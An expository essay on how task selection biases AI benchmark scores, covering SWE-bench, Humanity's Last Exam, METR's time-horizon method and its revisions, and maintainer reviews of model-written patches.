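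Later projects show how much larger the sampling frame could be. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a search of about 10 million pull requests in 32,000 repositories, which produced some 450,000 candidate tasks in Python alone. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) presents 1,319 newer tasks from 93 repositories, though its search also started from popular ones. *RepoLaunch* (2026) used software that automates installation to assemble 1,077 tasks in several programming languages from 431 repositories. It also collected issues specific to Windows, because earlier benchmarks had covered only Linux. All these tasks still come from public code, so companies' private software has no chance of selection.

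Public code is also used as training data. In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. A model that has seen the fix will probably do better on the task than on similar work in private code.

### What a program can score and a person can finish

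Automatic scoring is cheap and consistent, but it rules out many tasks. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching to score at least some answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes one collection of hard mathematics questions, each of which must have a unique answer that nobody could guess, such as a number, a polynomial or a formula. The answer may not be a proof, although proofs are a large part of a mathematician's work. SWE-bench also leaves out some tasks, because it omits accepted fixes if the programmer didn't change any tests.

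Many benchmarks also include only tasks that a person has completed or judged solvable. Every SWE-bench task comes with a fix that a programmer wrote and the project accepted, so issues that nobody managed to fix are excluded. According to the SWE-bench website, human annotators selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions, correct tests and enough information to find a solution. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of these that it could validate on its own computers (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Brand and Denain (2025) conclude in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark consists mostly of simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

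Paying people to complete the tasks also limits how long the tasks can be. A task that takes a specialist a month costs a month's pay for each human attempt. Evaluators who need human results for comparison, such as the evaluation organisation METR, which times people on its tasks, can therefore afford few tasks of that length. Long projects are then rare in the benchmark even if they are common in the target domain.

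Each of these filters is reasonable, since an evaluator learns little about a model from a vague task with a faulty test. But real work often includes vague requests, missing information and results that are hard to check, and a model may do worse on such work than on the tasks that pass the filters.

### What current models fail

A benchmark that models have nearly solved can't show which of them is best, so developers often throw out tasks that current models solve. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors first had to test each question on several leading models. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice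 question right, since it might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check, and human reviewers chose the final set from these.

The four models that had checked every question later scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. The exam's developers say these low scores are partly by design. They attribute the remaining correct answers to the models' inconsistency and warn that small gains near zero aren't strong evidence of progress.

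As a simplified example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 questions and a 10% chance of solving each of another 500, so it averages 50%. The benchmark's developers run it once and keep only the questions it fails, which are about 50 of the easier ones and 450 of the harder ones. On a second attempt, the model solves about 45 questions from each group, or 90 out of 500. Its score drops from 50% to 18%, although its ability hasn't changed.

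Now suppose a second model is equally able but has different strengths, so that questions that are hard for the first model are no harder than average for the second. The second model still scores 50% on the filtered benchmark. Real models share many strengths and weaknesses, so the gap would usually be smaller, but the models used for filtering are at a disadvantage. Models released after Humanity's Last Exam have scored much higher on it. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Gemini 3. Much of this is surely real progress, but some of the improvement over the filtering models may come from the filter.

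Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail all of these and 160 of the others. Questions with wrong keys then make up 16% of the questions kept, up from 3% of those submitted. Reviewers can remove some of them, but the exam's reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close check of 99 of the exam's physics questions found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible answers. The developers' own audit estimated that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of the public questions.

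The same thing happens without a deliberate filter once models have solved most of the sound tasks. OpenAI examined the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 80% may therefore be much closer to the highest score an honest solver could get than to 100%.

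*Humanity's First Exam* applies a filter of this kind to easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed it to test how reliably models handle elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in a picture. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. The question also had to be easy for people and have "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. They developed these questions into 136 families of four related prompts.

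The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all four versions of a question. The filter favours questions that models answer less reliably, so this result doesn't mean that leading models are unreliable on 14% of everyday questions. If all five filtering models solve a question 99% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the question has an 18% chance of producing the failure it needs to be included. If they solve it 90% of the time, the chance is 88%. Selecting for "shock value" narrows the choice further. Kelly and colleagues can show that such failures exist and compare models on them, but estimating how common they are in ordinary use would require a sample of ordinary questions.

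### The size of the bias

The effect of all these filters depends on two quantities for each task in the universe. One is π, the probability that the task ends up in the benchmark. The other is y, the model's chance of solving it. For a benchmark with a fixed number of tasks, the expected score is the average of πy divided by the average of π. Subtracting the true success rate, which is the average of y, gives the bias:

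bias = Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

The covariance Cov(π, y) is positive if the tasks most likely to enter the benchmark are also the ones the model is most likely to solve. If inclusion is unrelated to success, the covariance and the bias are both zero, even if some tasks are far more likely to be included than others. Because the covariance is divided by the average of π, only relative chances matter. Doubling every task's chance of selection doubles the benchmark's expected size but leaves the bias unchanged.

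Suppose 30% of the tasks in a domain are clean, with a clear description and a reliable test, and the other 70% are messy. A model solves 80% of the clean tasks and 30% of the messy ones, so its true success rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. Developers build a benchmark of 400 tasks, of which 360 are clean, because clean tasks are easier to collect and score. The model's expected score on this benchmark is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

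The formula gives the same answer. If the domain contains 40,000 tasks, the benchmark includes 3% of the clean ones (360 of 12,000) and about 0.14% of the messy ones (40 of 28,000). The average chance of inclusion is 1%, the covariance is 0.003, and the bias is 0.003/0.01 = 0.30.

The developers would report 0.75 ± 0.04, which is far from the true rate of 0.45. Collecting 4,000 tasks with the same mix would narrow the interval to 0.75 ± 0.01 but leave the bias unchanged. An estimate from three tasks drawn at random from the whole domain would have a typical error of about 29 points, slightly less than the 30-point error from the 400 tasks.

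The formula also applies when a filter removes the questions a model solves. In the example with 1,000 questions, a question's chance of inclusion is one minus the model's chance of solving it. The covariance is then −0.16 and the average chance of inclusion is 0.5, so the bias is −0.16 / 0.5 = −0.32, and the score falls from 50% to 18%.

Selecting clean tasks usually raises a score, while removing tasks that too many models solve lowers it. Many benchmarks do both. *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, for example, includes only mathematics questions that have easily checked answers and that at most three of five chosen models solve. Without results from outside the benchmark, nobody can tell whether the score is too high or too low.

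### How many random tasks is a biased benchmark worth?

If the universe is a finite list of tasks, the error can also be written in terms of a correlation. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the identity for surveys:

error = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the number of tasks in the universe, n is the number in the benchmark, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's results over the universe. The correlation r is between the model's result on a task and whether the task is in the benchmark, coded as 1 or 0. The identity holds exactly, however the tasks were chosen, because it only rewrites the difference between two averages.

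Suppose a benchmark contains 200 of the 10,000 tasks in its universe, and r is 0.05. The square root is √(9,800/200) = 7, so the error is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 standard deviations. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) defines the *effective sample size* as the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. A random sample of m tasks has a typical error of about 1/√m standard deviations. Setting this equal to 0.35 gives m ≈ 8, so the 200 tasks give an estimate about as accurate as eight random tasks would.

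Even a correlation of 0.05 implies a substantial difference in the chances of selection. If the model always gives the same result on the same task and solves half of the 10,000, then σ is 0.5 and the error is 17.5 points, for a score of 67.5%. The benchmark then contains 135 of the 5,000 tasks that the model can solve and 65 of the 5,000 that it can't, so solvable tasks were about twice as likely to be included (2.7% versus 1.3%). Filters for clear descriptions and working tests could easily produce that ratio. In the example with clean and messy tasks, clean ones were 21 times as likely to be included, and the correlation was still only about 0.06.

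Random selection keeps r very small. Its typical size is about 0.01 for a random draw from 10,000 tasks, and it shrinks further as the universe grows. Convenience sampling has no mechanism for keeping r small. Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and saying so in a large election survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support about as accurately as a random sample of 400. Meng warns that collecting more data of this kind makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

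Effective sample size has more than one definition. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual one, from Leslie Kish, covers only the precision lost from unequal weighting and ignores selection bias. Meng's definition includes selection bias, so a benchmark with a large effective sample size under Kish's definition can have a tiny one under Meng's.

Meng's identity requires a universe of tasks with a definite size, N. The 450,000 candidates in *SWE-rebench* would qualify, but "all the programming tasks a company might have" would not. Choosing a huge N and keeping r at 0.05 doesn't solve the problem, because that value of r may be impossible. For example, if a benchmark contains 200 tasks from a universe of a million, and the model solves half of that universe, r can't exceed about 0.014 even if the model solves every task in the benchmark. The covariance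 formula avoids this difficulty because it uses only the tasks' relative chances of inclusion.

An evaluator also can't estimate r from the benchmark results alone, because every task in the benchmark has the same value for inclusion. Researchers can estimate r for a poll after the election by comparing the poll with the actual vote, but an evaluator needs results on tasks outside the benchmark, or at least a rough idea of r from similar benchmarks. Without either, the evaluator can still try plausible values. In the example with 10,000 tasks, an r of 0.02 would mean an error of 7 points instead of 17.5. Reweighting the tasks can reduce a bias whose source is known, but it can't represent tasks that had no chance of selection.

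### When comparisons survive

Developers often defend convenience samples on the grounds that they only want to compare models, and that an error which affects every score equally leaves the differences unchanged. For models A and B, the bias in the difference between their scores is

Cov(π, y_A − y_B) / mean(π)

The bias in A's lead over B is zero whenever that lead is unrelated to which tasks get into the benchmark. Suppose model A solves 80% of clean tasks and 30% of messy ones, as before, and model B solves 70% and 20%. A leads by 75% to 65% on the benchmark and by 45% to 35% in the whole domain. Both benchmark scores are 30 points too high, but the 10-point lead is correct.

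Survey researchers have made a similar defence. Critics used Meng's framework to argue that two huge surveys had overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, and that a much smaller traditional poll had been more accurate. *Big data, big problems* (2021) replies that one of the surveys was built to detect local trends quickly, which requires a very large sample. Meng's correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for that, because a survey that is always ten points too high can still correctly show a five-point rise in vaccination.

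There is some evidence that models share these biases. Models ranked in the same order on new ImageNet photographs, although every score fell. On SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues found that different models' success rates rose and fell together across the 12 projects. But the models often solved different tasks within those projects. When the researchers showed models the files that needed changing, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b, which they had trained themselves, solved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of those 91. A filter that happened to favour one model's set of tasks could change which came out ahead.

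The defence fails when one model gains more than another from the way developers chose the tasks. Suppose model B had solved 90% of the clean tasks and 20% of the messy ones, perhaps because its developers had trained it heavily on problems with clear descriptions and automatic tests. B would then lead A by 83% to 75% on the benchmark but trail it by 41% to 45% in the whole domain. The same could happen if B's training data had included more of the public fixes than A's. The benchmark would also put A at a disadvantage if its developers had used A, but not B, to filter the tasks. A trend over time has the same weaknesses, because developers have had longer to train newer models on public tasks and newer models were usually not used to filter those tasks.

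Even a bias that every model shares doesn't cancel out when one model's score is compared with a fixed limit, such as the 20% that would trigger stronger safeguards. The model in the example with 1,000 questions solves 50% of them, but it would score 18% on the filtered benchmark and so appear to be below the limit.

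## What does METR's time horizon estimate, and how does it change with the tasks?

A model scores a higher percentage on a benchmark of mostly easy tasks than on one of mostly hard tasks, so the percentage means little to someone who doesn't know the mix. METR, an evaluation organisation that times people on its tasks, instead reports a model's *50% time horizon*, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model has an even chance of success. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they solve, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

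### From human times to a horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks from three pools. HCAST supplies 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. SWAA supplies 66 short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. The other five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks in which the aim is to optimise a result.

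To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

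Each model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, h is its 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's results most probable. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

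p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model has h = 2 hours and β = 1, its chance of success is 80% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would be the same but the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

This is nearly the two-parameter formula of item response theory, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. However, the slope varies by model instead of by task, and METR sets difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it from the models' results. If human time captured difficulty, doubling the number of long tasks would lower every model's percentage score but barely change its horizon. But some two-hour tasks are much harder for models than others, so the horizon can depend on which ones are in the suite.

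The suite's tasks are grouped into about 80 families of one to 20 related tasks. METR gives each task a weight of 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four tasks that have no relatives. With these weights, the horizon describes something between the average task and the average family. Weighting all tasks equally would let the largest families dominate, while weighting all families equally would discard most of the information in the large ones.

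### Which universe the error bars assume

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*, which imitates building a new suite. METR draws task families at random from the real suite, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

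This procedure treats the task families as a random sample of the families METR might equally well have built, so the interval describes the model's horizon over that wider set. An interval for the horizon on exactly these 228 tasks would be much narrower, because only the model's attempts would vary.

The choice of tasks affects the horizon estimate far more than luck on each attempt. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, differences between tasks would account for two thirds of the variance in single attempts. If each task's score were instead the average of six attempts, they would account for about 92% of the variance in those scores.

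No list or rule defines the population of task families that the suite is meant to sample. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors calls the distribution behind the suite "not super well-defined" and notes that every task is self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. The bootstrap resamples only the kinds of task that METR has already built. It also holds the human times and the shape of the curve fixed, so errors in those do not widen the interval.

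The intervals are still wide. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

### A change of tasks as a natural experiment

Version 1.0 of the suite had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR dropped 15 of these, revised 53 and left roughly 100 unchanged, then added 73 tasks from HCAST that had since passed quality checks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, seven of which appear below with their horizons in minutes.

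| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven models ranked in the same order on the old and new tasks, but the ratios between their horizons changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 109% longer than GPT-5's on the old tasks and 50% longer on the new ones.

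Modest changes in success rates can produce changes this large in the horizon. Suppose a model with β = 1 solves half of the two-hour tasks in one suite and 60% of those in another, with matching improvements at other lengths. Its horizon is two hours on the first suite and three on the second. A ten-point difference in accuracy, which the choice of tasks could easily produce, raises the horizon by 50%.

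METR also changed the software that runs the tasks, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. This gave the models a different scaffold, so the comparison between versions combines the effects of the new task suite and the new software. To separate them, METR ran three models on both suites with both Vivaria and Inspect. The horizons are again in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
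|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% with the Vivaria software and 53% with Inspect, and shortened GPT-4o's. The choice of software made little difference on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old ones. METR attributes most of the changes between versions to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

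Six of the seven new estimates in the first table fall inside the old confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the intervals account for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, while about two thirds of the tasks in version 1.1 also appeared in version 1.0, some in revised form. Estimates from two suites that share so many tasks should agree more closely than the intervals suggest.

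The growth rate also changed. From 2023 onwards, the horizons of leading models doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones, which is 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth per year. The two calculations used slightly different sets of models, but the rate changed mainly because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. From 2024 onwards, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones. Over the whole period since 2019, it was 196 days on both, though METR had to reuse the old estimates for the three earliest models.

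METR thinks the new tasks probably come from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty", which it says is natural when a developer updates a suite without rigid selection criteria. The distribution of difficulty apparently also changed with the new ImageNet test set. METR considers the new suite an improvement and accepts that it estimates a slightly different quantity.

### How far a single model's horizon can move

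By early 2026, the strongest models were solving most of the tasks in the suite, so their time horizon estimates depended heavily on a few long tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR compared the main sources of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
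| Errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually 5–10% different, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

METR considers the first of these the most important. It has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and the tasks also differ in topic and messiness. The kind of task that happens to be common at a given length therefore has a lot of influence on the estimate.

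A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%, respectively. Each RE-Bench task also seems to be its own family, which would give it full weight, whereas a task in a family of 16 gets a quarter of that weight.

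Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Claude on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR believes the scores are legitimate. If so, the shorter horizon is no more correct than the longer one. Which is closer to the truth depends on what share of the long tasks the horizon is meant to cover are optimisation problems, and METR has never specified that. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours, Opus 4.6 would have exceeded the limit only when RE-Bench was included.

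A model's 50% time horizon can fall when its results improve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

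Errors in the task lengths probably make the horizons of the strongest models too long. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR may therefore list a task that takes eight hours as taking 20. Overestimates are likely to outnumber underestimates among the tasks with the longest listed times, so a model that solves those tasks gets credit for longer work than it has done. When METR capped all lengths at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

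METR researcher Ajeya Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, and notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval comes from extrapolating the curve to lengths for which METR had no data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

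### Does human time measure difficulty for a model?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested METR's assumption that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Using the 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is barely harder for a model. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

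This also affects the growth rate. On version 1.1, the leading models' horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in early 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. That rise spans the whole flat stretch, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from the scale itself. But growth didn't slow down beyond the flat stretch. The horizon grew about twelvefold in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6.

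Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique of the statistical method, argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Hard tasks reduce the horizon more than easy tasks extend it, so the critique puts the true 80% horizons at about a tenth of METR's figures. That estimate may be too low, because METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, and the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon. METR's own alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to a factor of two. The 80% horizon is clearly less certain than the 50% one, and METR's January note describes it as something of an afterthought. According to the same note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

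Human times also depend on who does the task and how METR averages the results. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human data. METR discards failed human attempts because, as its earlier note explained, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Taking these failures into account lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look too short and the growth rate wrong as well.

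On some collections of tasks, human effort may not predict a model's success at all. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. METR's January note could not explain this.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on the topics of a few tasks, perhaps without meaning to. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data then contained only 14 tasks of that length, on topics that were public. The effect of RE-Bench on Opus 4.6 shows that a handful of tasks can change an estimate considerably. METR's check on private tasks only partly addresses this concern. Most models had similar horizons without the public tasks,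 which counts against memorised solutions, but training on the right topics would improve results on private tasks too. A commenter on the post replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets, not on these few tasks.

### Why the growth trend is more robust

If METR's tasks made every model's estimated horizon ten times too long, every point on a logarithmic scale would move up by the same amount, so the trend line would keep its slope. Predictions of when models will reach a given horizon would be too early by 3.3 doublings, which is 14 months if the doubling time is 131 days and 21 months if it is 196 days. The horizons on the plot range from seconds to hours, so even large errors in individual estimates have little effect on the slope.

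The January note's author takes the same view, standing by the long-run slope and the forecast based on it, but not by the exact horizon of any particular model. The author sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The growth rate depends somewhat on the tasks. A working month of 167 hours is about five doublings above the horizon of Opus 4.5. Five doublings take 2.3 years at the old suite's rate and 1.8 years at the new suite's rate. Evidence can thus show rapid exponential growth and still leave a forecast uncertain by half a year, even if the trend continues unchanged.

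A bias that grows over time would be more serious, because it would make the horizon seem to double faster than it does on ordinary software work. Developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can score, and METR's tasks can be scored this way. Suppose this training made the measured horizon twice as long as the horizon on ordinary work at first, and eight times as long two years later. At 131 days per doubling, the measured horizon would double 5.6 times in those two years, but two of the doublings would come from the growing bias. The horizon on ordinary work would double only 3.6 times, or about once every 200 days.

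Similar trends on other benchmarks would not necessarily rule out such a bias. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the other benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. In many of them, annotators guessed the human times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and developers train their models for all of them. The article concludes that the errors are too closely related for the benchmarks to confirm one another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures but notes that these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

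### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR expects horizons to differ between fields by orders of magnitude. When it applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software.

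Horizons also differ within computing. *WeirdML Time Horizons* describes the same calculation on a different set of machine-learning tasks. The doubling time was 4.8 months, or about 146 days, which is close to METR's figure since 2023. The horizons themselves were much longer:

| Model | METR, version 1.1 | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 14.5 hours |
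| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 37.7 hours |

The two suites give fairly similar growth rates, but their time horizons for each model differ by a factor of three to seven. Either figure for Opus 4.6 would be misleading as a general estimate of how long a machine-learning task the model can handle.

METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. If a field shared software's growth rate but had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, it would be between two and three and a half years behind. But the software results don't guarantee that the growth rates match. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between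 June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index, so some of the gap may come from that estimate rather than from the difference between METR's tasks and office work.

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company or code base, so they resemble a new contractor's work more than an experienced employee's. METR's original study found that models did worse on messier tasks. Later work found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

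In November 2026, METR extended its measurements to some of this messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks than the original, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but results were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations requires deciding what is worth measuring, and a long time horizon on tasks that come with instructions and a scoring program provides little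 evidence of that skill.

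## Do benchmark scores predict performance on real work?

To check whether a benchmark score predicts performance on a job, evaluators have to look at results from the job itself. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and most found that models did much worse at the work than one would expect from their benchmark scores.

### Three causes of a gap

A model can do worse on real work than on a benchmark for at least three reasons. The work may involve *different tasks*, such as longer projects or projects in other fields. People may apply *stricter scoring*, for example by requiring a program to be readable as well as correct. Or the model may be *missing context* that every employee has, such as which of two spreadsheets is up to date.

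To measure these causes separately, an evaluator has to change one condition at a time. Suppose a model solves 80% of the programming tasks in a benchmark. It solves 60% of a company's own tasks when it gets all the background and automatic tests check the results. Its score falls to 45% without the background, and to 30% if engineers then judge the results instead of tests. Different tasks account for 20 points of the gap, missing background for 15 and stricter scoring for 15. An evaluator who knows only the 80% and 30% scores can't divide the gap this way. Changing the conditions in a different order could give a different split, because missing background may be the reason that engineers reject a result.

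### The same patches under two graders

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only how SWE-bench Verified is scored. Maintainers, the programmers who decide which patches (sets of changes to the code) a project accepts, replaced automatic tests as the judges of the models' work. Epoch AI explains that the models see the same code and problem description as a maintainer would.

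METR paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for how strict the maintainers were.

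On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks, but the maintainers would have accepted their patches on only about 21%. The adjustment narrows this gap from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some patches failed review because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the code. Models with similar test results also differed under review. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models at code quality.

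The standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap, because METR treated the 68% as exact. That figure is based on 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. This uncertainty alone could put the adjusted gap anywhere from 17 to 30 points. Three projects are also a small sample of software, though the gap appeared in all of them.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such patches from 27 tasks and found wrongly rejected patches on only one task. OpenAI's audit had found far more faulty tests, but it looked at the tasks that models failed most often. If METR's check missed some faulty tests, the true gap is smaller than METR estimated.

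The experiment shows how much the grader matters, but missing context may have caused some of the defects the maintainers noticed. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with style and conventions, and it doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work.

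METR found weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Adjusted approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Epoch AI's own work

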